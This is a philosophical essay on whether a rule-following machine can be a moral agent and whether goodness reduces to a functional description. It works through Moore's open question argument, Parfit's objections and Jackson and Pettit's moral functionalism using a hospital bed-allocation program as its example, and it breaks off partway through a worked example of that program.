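# Can a Rule-Following System Act Morally, and Is Goodness Reducible to a Functional Description?

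## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. One of its long-running disputes is whether goodness is just a property that can be described without moral words, such as producing pleasure or helping people cooperate. Philosophers who work on agency ask what a thing needs in order to act, rather than merely move or react, and what more it needs before it can deserve praise or blame for its acts.

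Computers have brought the two questions together because they turn inputs into outputs by rules, and we can describe how they do so without moral words. If goodness can be reduced to a description of this kind, it doesn't follow that a computer could be good just by fitting it, nor does it follow from goodness being irreducible that no computer could ever act morally. Explaining why requires some terms and one small example.

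### Effects, agency and moral concern

A machine can be morally significant in the undisputed sense that what it does matters to somebody. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts how the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients during the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. It does not follow from these terrible effects that the machine acted wrongly, as a careless nurse would have.

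The question is whether a machine can act morally. Philosophers call a being that can do so a moral agent. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) defines one as "a genuine source of moral action", roughly something that can act from moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. But writers use the term loosely. In a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) counts eight things they have meant by it, from having obligations to being answerable to others. Some philosophers have redefined it outright. Floridi and Sanders require only that a system be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, so a search-and-rescue dog is a moral agent and some software can be one too. Someone who accepts that definition and someone who insists on responsibility may seem to disagree about machines when they disagree only about what "moral agent" means.

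A further meaning concerns what others owe the machine. A moral patient is a being that deserves moral consideration for its own sake. The common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but some patients, such as infants, cannot yet act morally. Semler sees no obvious reason why an agent must be a patient, and stays neutral because defining agency to include patienthood would prejudge what agency requires. We can therefore ask whether machines can act morally without deciding whether they deserve moral consideration.

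Moral agency and moral status are easy to confuse because the same people often raise both. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, states in the document it calls Claude's constitution that it wants Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". That aim concerns agency. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company also entertains the idea that Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status", which bears on what people might owe to Claude.

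### Four kinds of ethical agent

There are many possibilities between a machine with moral effects and a being like an adult human, and the philosopher Moor gives the usual classification of them in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races also qualify, because they reduce the exploitation of children as jockeys. An *implicit ethical agent* is one whose designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when the ground is near, and cash machines that check a customer's balance and limit daily withdrawals.

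An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, judge what to do, and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act, are a fictional example. A *full ethical agent* also makes such judgements and can often justify them, and it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

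One machine can belong to more than one kind, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The contested border is between explicit and full agents. Moor thinks that explicit agents can already act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, though they may have neither consciousness nor free will. Semler replies that only the full agent seems to match what philosophers mean by a moral agent. Most of the argument over machines is about what, if anything, explicit agents lack that full agents have.

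### A program that allots a bed

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it. A program gives each patient a score:

score = urgency (0 to 10) × chance of benefit (0 to 1)

Patient P is in great danger but unlikely to gain much from intensive care. Patient Q is in less danger and likelier to gain.

- P: 9 × 0.4 = 3.6
- Q: 6 × 0.7 = 4.2

The bed goes to Q.

The bed program is an ethical impact agent. It is also an implicit one, since somebody at the hospital decided that urgency and benefit should count and that age or income should not. It is hard to call it explicit, because it always combines two conflicting considerations in the same way, and if Q had refused intensive care, the formula could not have taken that into account. More capable programs might do better. Moor expected that machines would eventually have to decide whom to help first after a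 disaster, and thought they might do it more fairly than people.

A functional description defines a thing by what it does: what it takes in, how its states affect one another, and what it puts out. Such descriptions can be more or less detailed, and the bed program illustrates three levels of detail.

The coarsest description is a table of inputs and outputs. If staff enter urgency in whole numbers and chance of benefit in tenths, with 11 possible values for each, a patient can have 11 × 11 = 121 different entries, and two patients can have 121 × 121 = 14,641 combinations. A table with a row for each combination, marked P, Q or tie, fully describes the program's input-output behaviour but not how the program gets from the inputs to the output.

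A finer description gives the procedure. The bed program multiplies twice and compares the results. A different program could divide Q's urgency by P's (6/9, about 0.67), divide P's chance of benefit by Q's (0.4/0.7, about 0.57), and pick Q because the first ratio is larger. This program always gives the same answer as the bed program if no entry is zero. A program that does no arithmetic and looks up the right row in a stored copy of the table also always gives the same answer.

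A still finer description gives the causal roles of the inner states, meaning what causes each one and what it affects. The program's record of P's urgency is a stored number that a nurse types in and the program uses in one multiplication. It has no other role. A doctor's belief that P is close to death may come from looking at P as well as from the chart. It may lead the doctor to recheck the 0.4, and it can still influence the doctor's thinking the next morning about whether to change the rule. A doctor and a program could agree on all 14,641 rows and still differ in what causes their inner states and what those states affect.

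This matters because people who call a mind "functional" usually mean the finest-grained description. Functionalism about belief, as Semler summarises it, requires the right causal relations among mental states, sensory inputs and behaviour, so matching a good doctor's table would not be enough. The complaint that a machine "only produces the right outputs" is therefore an objection to the coarsest description and may not apply to the others.

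People also describe computers as if they had minds. A nurse might say that the program "thinks Q will do better". Moor takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that one can explain a computer by its physical makeup, by its design, or by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs and goals, and that the third way is often the most convenient. But Moor adds that this way of talking can be purely instrumental, so the nurse can use it to predict what the program will do without supposing that it believes anything. Some philosophers think that having a belief is just behaving in a way that fits this kind of explanation, while others think it also requires the right inner states.

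### The vocabulary of metaethics

A claim is *normative* if it concerns what someone ought to do or has reason to do. For example, "Q ought to have the bed" is normative, but "Q's chance of benefit is 0.7" is not.

*Natural* is harder to define. As a working definition, a natural property is one that people can describe without moral words and study empirically, as they study temperature or blood pressure. Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight proposals, including that natural properties are those that confer causal powers and that they are those that figure in the laws of nature. It declines to choose among them, calling the attempt a "fool's errand". Suikkanen (2016), in *Naturalism in Metaethics*, finds that most of the proposals share an underlying issue, which is whether morality is independent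 of empirical and scientific investigation.

*Reduction* means showing that one property is the same as another, described in other terms. Being water and being H₂O, for example, are a single property with two descriptions. Whether a property is natural is a separate question from whether it is reducible. Some naturalists, such as Nicholas Sturgeon, hold that moral properties are natural but do not reduce to anything else. G. E. Moore (a different philosopher from Moor) thought goodness was non-natural and irreducible. But at one stage he held that *rightness* was non-natural and reducible, since he took a right act to be the one with the best outcome.

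*Supervenience* is a weaker relation than reduction. Moral features supervene on natural ones if things cannot differ morally without also differing naturally. Suppose a second hospital matches the first in every natural detail, including the patients' histories and the state of the world outside. If giving Q the bed is right in one, it is right in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) quotes a description of this thesis as the "least controversial thesis in metaethics". The thesis leaves open whether moral features are identical to natural ones.

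The main positions differ on what someone is doing when they say "It was right to give Q the bed". Moral realists think the speaker is stating an objective fact, or trying to. Naturalists among them add that the fact is a natural one. *Analytic naturalists* think we could in principle show this by analysing what moral words mean, as we can show that a vixen is a female fox. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's *moral functionalism* is a version of this view in which a moral word names whatever property plays a certain role in common moral thought. *Synthetic naturalists* think the link between the moral and the natural has to be discovered, as it was with water and H₂O.

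*Non-naturalists* are realists who hold that moral properties exist and are neither identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. *Non-cognitivists* think a moral sentence expresses an attitude or a plan, something closer to approval than to belief, rather than describing the act. *Error theorists* think a speaker who uses such a sentence is trying to state a moral fact but fails, because there are no moral facts.

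### Why the two questions are independent

Whether goodness is reducible and whether a machine could act morally are separate questions, and a reasonable person could hold any of the four combinations of answers. "Could" means that some possible machine would qualify. Semler, for example, accepts this in principle but argued in January 2025 that the AI systems of the time did not qualify.

A philosopher who thinks that goodness just is the relief of suffering could take either side on whether a machine can act morally. She might believe that a machine with the right inner organisation could recognise suffering, treat it as a reason, and so act morally. Or she might believe that no machine could, because acting morally requires feeling. Semler collects several views of the second kind, including Véliz's claim that algorithms are "moral zombies" because they lack sentience and Rodogno's argument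 that understanding wrongness requires moral emotions. Neither claim implies anything about what goodness is. On such views, a device might measure the relief of suffering exactly without acting for anybody's sake.

Non-naturalists can divide in the same way. They think goodness is a further property that no natural description captures, and most of them think people learn about it by reasoning or intuition rather than through the senses. People do this with their brains, so if what matters about a brain is how its states work together, a machine whose states worked together in the same way could know about goodness too. Suikkanen describes the difficulty of explaining how anyone could know of a property that nobody can observe and that stands outside the causal order, but this is no easier to explain for humans than for machines.

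Another non-naturalist may hold that acting morally requires consciousness or free will, and that machines can have neither. This person answers no to both questions and needs a separate argument for each, because proving that goodness is irreducible would not show that machines lack anything needed to act morally.

Non-cognitivists and error theorists also reject the reduction, because they think there is no property of goodness to reduce. A non-cognitivist must then decide whether a machine could have the attitudes that moral judgements express. An error theorist thinks that no act is strictly right, including a doctor's, but can still ask whether a machine could do what people do when they deliberate and act on the result.

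Frank and Klincewicz (2016) question this separation in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*. They argue that the requirements for a machine that makes moral judgements depend heavily on prior metaethical commitments. A realist can hope for a machine that works like a microscope, detecting moral properties people miss, while an antirealist can hope only for one that works like a weather model, reproducing what people do when they judge. The requirements also depend on whether moral judgement involves motivation. Internalists hold that nobody sincerely judges an act wrong without being at least somewhat moved to avoid it, so their machine would need motivation as well as beliefs. Externalists would not require motivation, because they think a person can judge an act wrong and not care.

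Frank and Klincewicz are right that these commitments change the specification, but mostly because of what they imply about the psychology of moral judgement, not about whether goodness is reducible. A synthetic naturalist and a non-naturalist can agree that moral judgements are beliefs and that beliefs alone do not motivate. They will then require the same inner workings of a machine, even though they disagree about whether goodness is reducible. The microscope is a partial exception, because an instrument can detect only what has effects, and naturalists are the ones who tend to think moral properties have effects. That affects how a machine might find out what is good, but doesn't settle whether it could act on what it found. Frank and Klincewicz also allow that simulating moral judgement is compatible with every metaethical position.

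This independence is easy to miss because philosophers apply the word "functional" both to machines and to moral words. When Semler calls an approach to moral agency functionalist, he means that the tests for being an agent should be observable and that things made of different materials could pass them. Jackson and Pettit's moral functionalism is a view about how a word such as "good" gets its meaning. Many words are defined by a role. "Poison", for example, applies to whatever sickens or kills those who swallow it, and this definition has no bearing on whether a machine that sorts poisons from foods has anything like a mind. Similarly, "right" might name whatever property plays a certain role in moral thought, and the bed program has a function in the hospital, but it doesn't follow from either or both of these that the program acted rightly when it gave Q the bed.

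## Moore's open question argument

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) gave the best-known argument that goodness is irreducible. He argued that whatever definition of "good" someone offers, people can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Much of later metaethics grew out of attempts to work out what the argument proves, and most philosophers now think it proves less than Moore supposed.

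### The argument step by step

Moore saw three possibilities. "Good" might stand for something complex, which we could define by describing its parts and how they fit together, as we could with a horse. It might mean nothing at all. Or it might stand for something simple, which has no parts and cannot be defined. He argued for the third possibility by ruling out the other two.

Moore tested his argument on a definition he considered one of the more plausible, that to be good is to be "that which we desire to desire". If a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she wanted to go for a run instead, then on this definition the run is good and the cigarette isn't, which seems about right. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* traces the idea to Bertrand Russell, who proposed it in an 1897 talk to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge. David Lewis defended a more elaborate version in 1989.

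Moore's case against the definition goes like this:

1. Suppose that "A is good" means "A is one of the things we desire to desire".
2. We can ask "Is it good to desire to desire A?", and we understand this question as well as we understand "Is A good?"
3. If the definition were correct, we would then be asking whether the desire to desire A is one of the things we desire to desire. In other words, do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?
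4. But we have nothing so complicated in mind.
5. So "good" and "what we desire to desire" express different notions.

Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire might be good, but he argued that we understand what it would mean to doubt it. Nobody who knows the word "bachelor" can wonder in the same way whether bachelors are unmarried. And since we understand the question "Is this good?", the word "good" must mean something. Moore applied the same test to simple notions such as pleasure, observing that a person who asks whether pleasure is good is not asking whether pleasure is pleasant. He invited readers to try the test on any other definition.

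Philosophers call a question *open*, in this sense, if understanding the words isn't enough to answer it. Pigden restates the argument with three premises:

- *Openness*: for any natural description X, "Are X things good?" is an open question.
- *Transparency*: if two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
- *Meaning as reference*: the meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.

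The premises of openness and transparency together imply that "good" doesn't mean the same as any natural description. Adding the premise of meaning as reference yields Moore's conclusion that goodness is not a natural property. Pigden thinks the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### The "naturalistic fallacy"

Moore said that people who identify goodness with something else commit the "naturalistic fallacy". The name is misleading. Moore also accused people who define goodness as what God commands, and they are not naturalists. And the mistake, if it is one, isn't a fallacy in the usual sense of a bad inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on non-naturalism gives the example of someone who infers that drinking beer is good because it is pleasant. The inference is fine if we add the premise that whatever is pleasant is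 good, and even a non-naturalist could accept that premise. Moore objects only to the idea that the premise is true because being pleasant and being good are the same property.

Moore wasn't consistent about what the naturalistic fallacy was. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, finds at least three versions of the mistaken view in *Principia Ethica*: that good is definable, that it is identical with some other property, and that it is identical with some natural or metaphysical property. Moore later described his treatment of the subject as "a mass of confusions", though he still thought there was something true and important in it.

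The word "fallacy" fits a different argument of Moore's much better. Some followers of evolutionary ethics held that "good" means "more evolved", and then urged people to favour the more evolved because it is better. But if their definition is correct, their reason is only that the more evolved is more evolved, which is no reason to favour anything. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concludes that Moore exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. Pigden agrees about this argument, and points out that it doesn't apply to Russell, who was trying to explain why people who think something good tend to be motivated to pursue it, not telling people to pursue what they desire to desire. Pigden speculates that Moore devised the open question argument partly because he needed an argument that would work against Russell's definition.

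### Trying it on the bed program

The bed program scores P at 3.6 and Q at 4.2. Suppose the hospital's handbook defines "the right patient to admit" as "the patient with the highest score". Moore's argument was about "good", but it works just as well for "right" and "ought". We can therefore grant that Q has the highest score and ask whether admitting Q is right.

A nurse who asks this already knows the scores, so she isn't asking about them. She may be quite sure that the answer is yes. The question is still open in Moore's sense, because her confidence comes from her knowledge of the two patients and her views about fairness, not from knowing what the word "right" means.

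It is tempting to think that the question is open only because the formula is crude. It takes no account of how long each patient would live, or of whether Q wants to be in intensive care at all. So the hospital might try a better one:

score = urgency × chance of benefit × expected years of life (or 0 if the patient refuses)

If P can expect 20 more years and Q can expect 10, P now scores 3.6 × 20 = 72 and Q scores 4.2 × 10 = 42, so the bed goes to P. We can still ask whether admitting P is right. Somebody will object that counting years is unfair to old people, and this objection makes sense whether or not it is correct. Instead of using a formula, the hospital could define the right patient as the one a panel of doctors would choose if they were fully informed, calm and impartial about their own interests, which is a definition in the spirit of Russell and Lewis. But we can still ask whether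 the panel's choice would be right.

Each revision might resolve a moral complaint about the previous version, and the last one might always give the right patient the highest score. But "the patient with the highest score ought to have the bed" would still be a claim about who ought to have the bed, not an explanation of what "ought" means.

The open question argument also applies to Moore's own definition of "one ought to do x" as "x will produce the most good possible". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts, Russell soon pointed out that a person who says we ought to do what produces the most good isn't just saying that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore gave up the definition. This is a problem for anyone who takes openness as a sign of the non-natural, since "ought" and "most good" are both moral terms. An open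 question shows, if anything, that two notions are distinct, and both of them can be moral.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

In a 1939 article in *Mind*, William Frankena accused Moore of begging the question. He argued that nobody is entitled to call defining goodness a fallacy before showing that goodness is indefinable. Shackel (2021) replies in *Constructing a Moorean ‘open question’ argument* that Moore does try to show this, in the same section that sets out the test case, and that Frankena never addresses the attempt. Shackel is right that Moore's case doesn't rest on the label "fallacy", but a version of Frankena's complaint does apply to the argument itself. If an open question is one that the meanings of the words leave unsettled, a naturalist who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will say that "Are pleasant things good?" is closed. Moore can't use the question's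 openness against her without assuming that she is wrong about the meaning.

Defenders of Moore get around this by starting from the weaker claim that the question *seems* open to people who know how to use the words, which the naturalist can accept. They then argue that the best explanation for this is that the question is open. We normally treat questions about meaning this way. If competent speakers all had the impression that a bachelor might be married, we would conclude that "bachelor" doesn't mean "unmarried man".

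Shackel prefers a version of the argument that does not rely on openness. We hold two thoughts in mind, such as "Is A good?" and "Is A one of the things we desire to desire?", and notice that they are different thoughts. This version also avoids begging the question, since a person can notice the difference without having considered whether "good" is definable. It does require us to trust introspection, and Thomas Baldwin, who edited *Principia Ethica*, has objected that people are as fallible about their own thoughts as about their surroundings. Shackel answers that the argument requires only modest self-knowledge, about simple thoughts and familiar concepts.

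Either way, Moore's argument becomes an inference to the best explanation of why the question seems open, rather than a proof. Its strength depends on how well his explanation compares with its rivals.

### Definitions that nobody notices

One rival explanation is that a definition can be correct without being obvious. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few of them could state the rule. If a linguist showed them the rule, they might ask, "I see that this sentence breaks your rule, but is it ungrammatical?" The question would seem open to them even if the linguist had got the rule right. The moral functionalists Jackson and Pettit think moral words work similarly, so people can use "right" competently without recognising the theory that best explains how they use it.

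Moore was badly placed to resist this, because he spent much of his career analysing concepts. If every competent speaker could see at once that a correct definition was correct, no definition could teach anybody anything. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of analysis. Pigden concludes that the transparency premise is false.

Good definitions may surprise us at first, but the surprise usually wears off once we see that they only spell out what we already meant. Moore's defenders can reasonably reply that this doesn't happen with "good". Even people who become convinced that pleasure is the only good thing don't come to feel that "pleasure is good" just explains a word. The comparison with grammar is also imperfect, because people who agree on all the other facts can still disagree about what is right, but have much less room to disagree about grammar. Shackel admits, though, that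 some naturalists will say the question does close for them, and it is hard to see how either side could settle this by further introspection.

Pigden defends a weaker argument. If some competent speakers can clearly conceive of a thing that is X but not good, this is evidence, though not conclusive, that "good" doesn't mean "X". He applies this argument to Lewis's theory that good things are, roughly, the ones we would desire to desire under ideal conditions. Science fiction often presents human beings as aliens might see them, as a greedy species that ruins every planet it reaches. We can conceive that the extinction of such a species would be good, yet even ideal human beings would presumably not desire to desire it. So we can conceive of something as good without its being what we would ideally desire to desire.

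This kind of argument has to be made separately against each definition. It is easy to make against the bed program's original score, since anyone can imagine a top-scoring patient who has refused treatment. It is harder to make against the ideal panel, though perhaps informed, calm and disinterested doctors could still share a prejudice about whose lives are worth saving. A naturalist will reply that such a panel wasn't ideal. She then has to define "ideal" without using moral words, and her critics can look for a counterexample to the new definition.

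### Water and H₂O

Even if Moore is right about meanings, it doesn't follow that goodness is a separate property. People used the word "water" competently before they knew anything about hydrogen and oxygen. Someone could have asked "This is H₂O, but is it water?" without being confused about either word. Yet water is H₂O, and reflecting on the word would not have revealed that.

According to Pigden, Bob Durrant was perhaps the first to point out, in 1970, that Moore's argument needs the premise that words with different meanings stand for different properties. Without it, synthetic naturalists can agree with everything Moore says about the word "good" and still hold that goodness is a natural property, just as a chemist can agree that "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning and still hold that water is H₂O. In the hospital's case, being the right patient to admit might be the same property as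 having the highest score on some very good formula, even though nobody could learn this from the meanings of the words alone.

Some non-naturalists reply that goodness isn't like water. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who defended irreducible normative truths, argued that our idea of water has a gap in it. We think of water as whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and the discovery that water is H₂O fills the gap. In Parfit's view, our idea of goodness has no such gap for a scientific discovery to fill, because to be good is just to be good, not to have whatever property plays some role.

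Parfit may be right, but moral functionalists deny exactly this, so he can't assume it when arguing against them. Shackel likewise objects that naturalists can't assume "good" works like "water", since that is the point in dispute. Progress requires an account of how moral words get attached to properties. Richard Boyd has offered a causal account, and Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment to refute views of that kind.

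The part of Moore's argument that survives, then, concerns meanings or concepts. It gives some evidence that "good" doesn't mean the same as any natural description proposed so far, which counts against analytic naturalism, although not decisively. It doesn't show that goodness is a different property from, say, the relief of suffering, and it doesn't bear on the views of naturalists such as Sturgeon, who don't try to reduce goodness. According to *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy*, philosophers broadly agree that Moore failed to refute every kind of naturalism, but many still use his argument against the analytic kind.

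Merely defining "right" as whatever the hospital's bed program does therefore cannot show that the program acts rightly. But the property that makes an admission right may still be one that a program could compute.

### Other explanations of why the question seems open

Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express approval or plans, can explain the open question without supposing that "good" names a property. A nurse may know both patients' scores, their medical histories and every line of the program's code, and still be undecided about whom to admit. On their view, "Q has the highest score, but is admitting Q right?" seems open to her because she can know all these facts without yet favouring either choice.

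Frankena suggested in 1942 that ethical judgements seem irreducible because in making them we seem to tell somebody that he ought to do something. Darwall (2025) builds on this in *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics*, arguing that ethical questions stay open after we have settled all the other facts because they are about what to do, or what attitude to take, in response to those facts. If he is right, this helps explain why non-cognitivists benefited more from Moore's argument than Moore did. A judgement about what to do is closely tied to being moved to do it, and it is unclear how a mere description could be tied to motivation in that way.

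On this view, someone who says "The program did the right thing when it gave Q the bed" is expressing approval of giving Q the bed. Two engineers could agree on a complete functional description of the program and still disagree about whether it did right, without either missing a fact. Their disagreement would be one of attitude, and it would be the same if a doctor had given Q the bed.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, extends the argument to non-naturalists like Moore as well as naturalists. Suppose "ought" names a property, natural or not, and we know that we ought to give the bed to Q rather than P. Another community could use a different property, which he calls ought-twin, to decide what to do, the way we use ought, and by that standard P should get the bed. Clarke-Doane argues that if we knew both facts, we would still have to decide which to act on,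 so even full knowledge of what we ought to do leaves open what to do. He thinks only non-cognitivists escape this problem, by treating "What ought I to do?" as the question of what to do.

A realist can answer that a person who truly accepts that she ought, all things considered, to give Q the bed has nothing left to decide. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" a decision is just another factual relation, it will have a twin too, and if it is a commitment, the non-cognitivist was right. The realist might accept that settling a decision is a commitment, since a person can commit herself to an act *because* of a fact she has recognised. But the realist would then have to explain why it makes sense to commit oneself on the basis of this fact and not its twin.

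J. L. Mackie's error theory explains the open question differently. Mackie agreed with non-naturalists that when people call an act right, they are trying to attribute to it a property that no natural description captures, which is why natural descriptions seem to leave the question open. But he thought that no such property exists, because it would have to be able to motivate anyone just by being recognised, and nothing else we know of can do that.

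An error theorist therefore holds that "The program did the right thing" and "The program did something wrong" are both false. The error theorist can still say that Q was more likely to benefit, that the program followed hospital policy, and that most people would approve of what it did. The same would be true if a person had allocated the bed, because the error is in the moral vocabulary.

Non-naturalists, non-cognitivists and error theorists can all explain why the question seems open, and so can naturalists who believe in unobvious definitions or discovered identities. We therefore can't work out which of them is right just from the fact that it seems open. Each account also has other problems. Non-naturalists, for example, have difficulty explaining how we could know about goodness.

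### Parfit's normativity objection

Parfit wanted a conclusion about properties, which Moore had failed to reach, and he wanted it to hold against naturalists who appeal to water and H₂O. The objection he named the normativity objection can be put in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Even a discovered identity has to be one that our concepts allow. People could have discovered that heat was a fluid substance, or that it was the energy of moving molecules, but they could not have discovered that heat was a shade of blue or a medieval king.
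2. Our normative concepts, such as the concept of a reason or of what we ought to do, don't allow that a normative property might be a natural one.
3. So nobody could discover that a normative property is a natural property.

David Copp, a naturalist, accepts the premise about discovery and agrees that rightness couldn't turn out to be a rocket or a yellow rose. But on his own theory, rightness is a matter of conforming to standards that enable societies to meet their needs, and this suggestion is far less absurd than the one about the rocket. If our grasp of the concept ruled out both, we would expect both to strike us as absurd. This seems a good reply, because the example of heat shows that concepts rule out some identities, but not that they rule out all the ones naturalists care about.

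Howard and Laskowski (2019), in *The World is Not Enough*, think Parfit's work contains a better argument, which they present as a dilemma. Suppose a moral word is like a proper name, and its meaning is just the thing it refers to. You can't tell whether Bill is a yellow rose until you find out what "Bill" names. Likewise, we would have to investigate empirically to learn that rightness isn't a yellow rose, which is hard to believe. So the naturalist should say that moral words also carry a description that speakers know in advance, such as that rightness belongs to kinds of action.

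But Howard and Laskowski argue that once she admits that we know such things from the meanings of moral words, she must also explain how we know that a true moral principle doesn't hold because it is Monday, or because we are in Chicago. Like the truth that seven is prime, the principle holds however things happen to be in the world. Naturalists usually think of natural facts as located in space and time, so it seems that moral principles can't be natural facts.

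The naturalist can answer this part of the dilemma with one of Howard and Laskowski's own examples. They cite Socrates' identity with himself as a truth that holds however things happen to be, yet Socrates was a man who lived in a particular place at a particular time. Similarly, water is H₂O whatever day it is. If a moral principle states that two descriptions pick out one property, it could hold regardless of the day and the city, and the property could still be a natural one. The part about yellow roses is harder to answer, because the naturalist must say what speakers know about rightness just by understanding the word.

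### Parfit's triviality objection

Parfit's other objection resembles Moore's complaint about evolutionary ethics, but it is about facts and not about meanings. Tanyi (2006), in *Naturalism and Triviality*, explains it with the example of Joe, who wants to climb Mount Everest. Suppose that for Joe to have a reason to do something just is for it to satisfy one of his present desires. Joe might then reason as follows:

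1. Climbing Everest would satisfy a desire that I now have.
2. To say that I have a reason to climb is another way of reporting that same fact.
3. So I have a reason to climb Everest.

The objection is that Joe's reasoning makes no progress, because his conclusion reports the same fact he started with. When people reason about what to do, they take themselves to reach a further conclusion that bears on their decision. If the naturalist is right, there is no further conclusion to reach, and what Joe concludes loses its normative force. The objection applies whether the identity in step 2 is true by definition or is a scientific discovery like the one about water, because either way there is only one fact. So, if the objection works, it would succeed where Moore's argument failed. It would apply equally to a hospital that treated "Q ought to have the bed" as another report that Q has the highest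 score.

A naturalist could accept the result and say that normative conclusions are less exciting than we thought. Tanyi thinks this would leave us with an impoverished picture of deliberation, although he concedes that he doesn't know how to prove it. A naturalist could instead follow Sturgeon and deny that the normative fact is identical with the natural one, in which case Joe's conclusion would report something new. Tanyi rejects this because he thinks nobody has made good sense of properties that are distinct from natural properties and yet nothing over and above them.

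Tanyi finds Peter Railton's reply, vindicatory reductionism, the most promising. A reduction need not explain away the thing it reduces. We didn't stop believing in water when we learned what it was made of. Two reports of one fact can also play different roles in a person's reasoning. A thirsty chemist who thinks "This is pure H₂O, so it is water, so I can drink it" makes progress in her reasoning, even though "H₂O" and "water" name the same thing, because she connects the word "water" with drinking. Similarly, Joe connects the word "reason" with planning, justifying himself to other people, and regretting what he failed to do.

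Parfit's supporters can respond that this only describes how Joe thinks and doesn't show that satisfying a desire *deserves* the weight he gives to reasons. Tanyi accepts that the naturalist must show this, and so regards the triviality objection as a serious challenge but not a decisive one. To meet it, the naturalist must say what role goodness or reasons play in our thinking, and then find a natural property that plays that role.

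## Moral functionalism, or defining goodness by its role

Moore tested definitions of "good" one at a time. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), Jackson and Pettit agreed that no short definition of a single moral word would work, but they thought we could define all the moral words together. They modeled their theory on functionalism about the mind, which holds that "pain" gets its meaning from its place in a theory that everybody roughly knows, in which injuries cause pain, and pain causes distress and groaning. Similarly, they argued, "right", "fair" and "good" get their meanings from *folk morality*, the moral beliefs that ordinary people share. In *Moral Functionalism* (2023), they restate the theory and answer objections.

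### The three kinds of clause

Folk morality, as Jackson and Pettit describe it, contains three kinds of clause:

- *Input clauses* go from facts described in non-moral words to moral verdicts. For example, killing is typically wrong.
- *Internal role clauses* connect moral verdicts with each other. For example, doing what is best is always permissible.
- *Output clauses* connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

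People dispute many of the clauses. Some think that we ought always to do what is best, while others think this is too demanding. But the second group can still accept that doing what is best is permissible, so they reject one internal role clause and not the whole idea of such clauses.

Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument that these clauses give moral words their meaning is that people argue about the clauses when they debate moral theories. Take utilitarianism, which requires us to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Critics object that it implies punishing the innocent is not wrong in itself (an input clause), that it requires the best act even when the cost to the agent is enormous (an internal role clause), and that nobody could live by it (an output clause). Utilitarians try to explain these conflicts away. Jackson and Pettit think that utilitarians who succeeded every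 time would have nothing left to prove. Moral functionalism explains why, since utilitarianism would then satisfy the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

This argument seems weaker to me than it looks at first, because non-naturalists would argue about utilitarianism in the same way.

People who think rightness is a separate property can treat our considered moral judgements as the best evidence about it, and so test utilitarianism against the same judgements. They would only add that a theory could pass every test and still be false.

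Jackson and Pettit have a better argument, based on how people learn moral words. Parents point out examples of good and bad behaviour, show their children how to reason about them, and teach them how to act on the verdicts. These lessons match the three kinds of clause, and they explain how people come to mean the same thing by moral words. If those words instead named a property that nobody can observe, it would be harder to explain how a child could learn to pick it out, or how the English "morally good" and the Croatian "moralno dobro" could both come to name it.

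### Building the definition

Defining the moral words together seems circular. If we explain "right" partly in terms of "fair", and "fair" partly in terms of "right", someone who understands neither word has nowhere to start. Functionalists about the mind faced the same problem. Zhong (2010), in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation*, illustrates it with the desire for ice cream. Someone with this desire will buy ice cream when she sees it in a shop, but only if she believes she has enough money. So the definition of the desire must mention a belief, and the definition of that belief must mention other mental states.

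The solution is a technique that David Lewis developed, building on work by Frank Ramsey, for defining the theoretical terms of science. It has four steps:

1. Join all the clauses of folk morality into one long sentence, T(M1, ..., Mn), where M1 to Mn are the moral words.
2. Replace each moral word with a variable, which gives T(x1, ..., xn).
3. State that some properties fit: there are properties x1, ..., xn such that T(x1, ..., xn). Philosophers call this the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory.
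4. Read off the definition of each moral word from its place in the sentence.

For "right", the result is:

y is right if and only if there are properties x1, ..., xn such that y has xi and T(x1, ..., xn)

Here xi is the variable that replaced "right". The circle has gone, because no moral words remain on the right-hand side.

Suppose the staff of the hospital with one free bed have a very small folk morality, with two moral words and three clauses:

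- Input: if the patients' wealth determines who gets the bed, the allocation is not fair.
- Internal: an allocation is right only if it is fair.
- Output: staff who believe that an allocation is right tend to make it.

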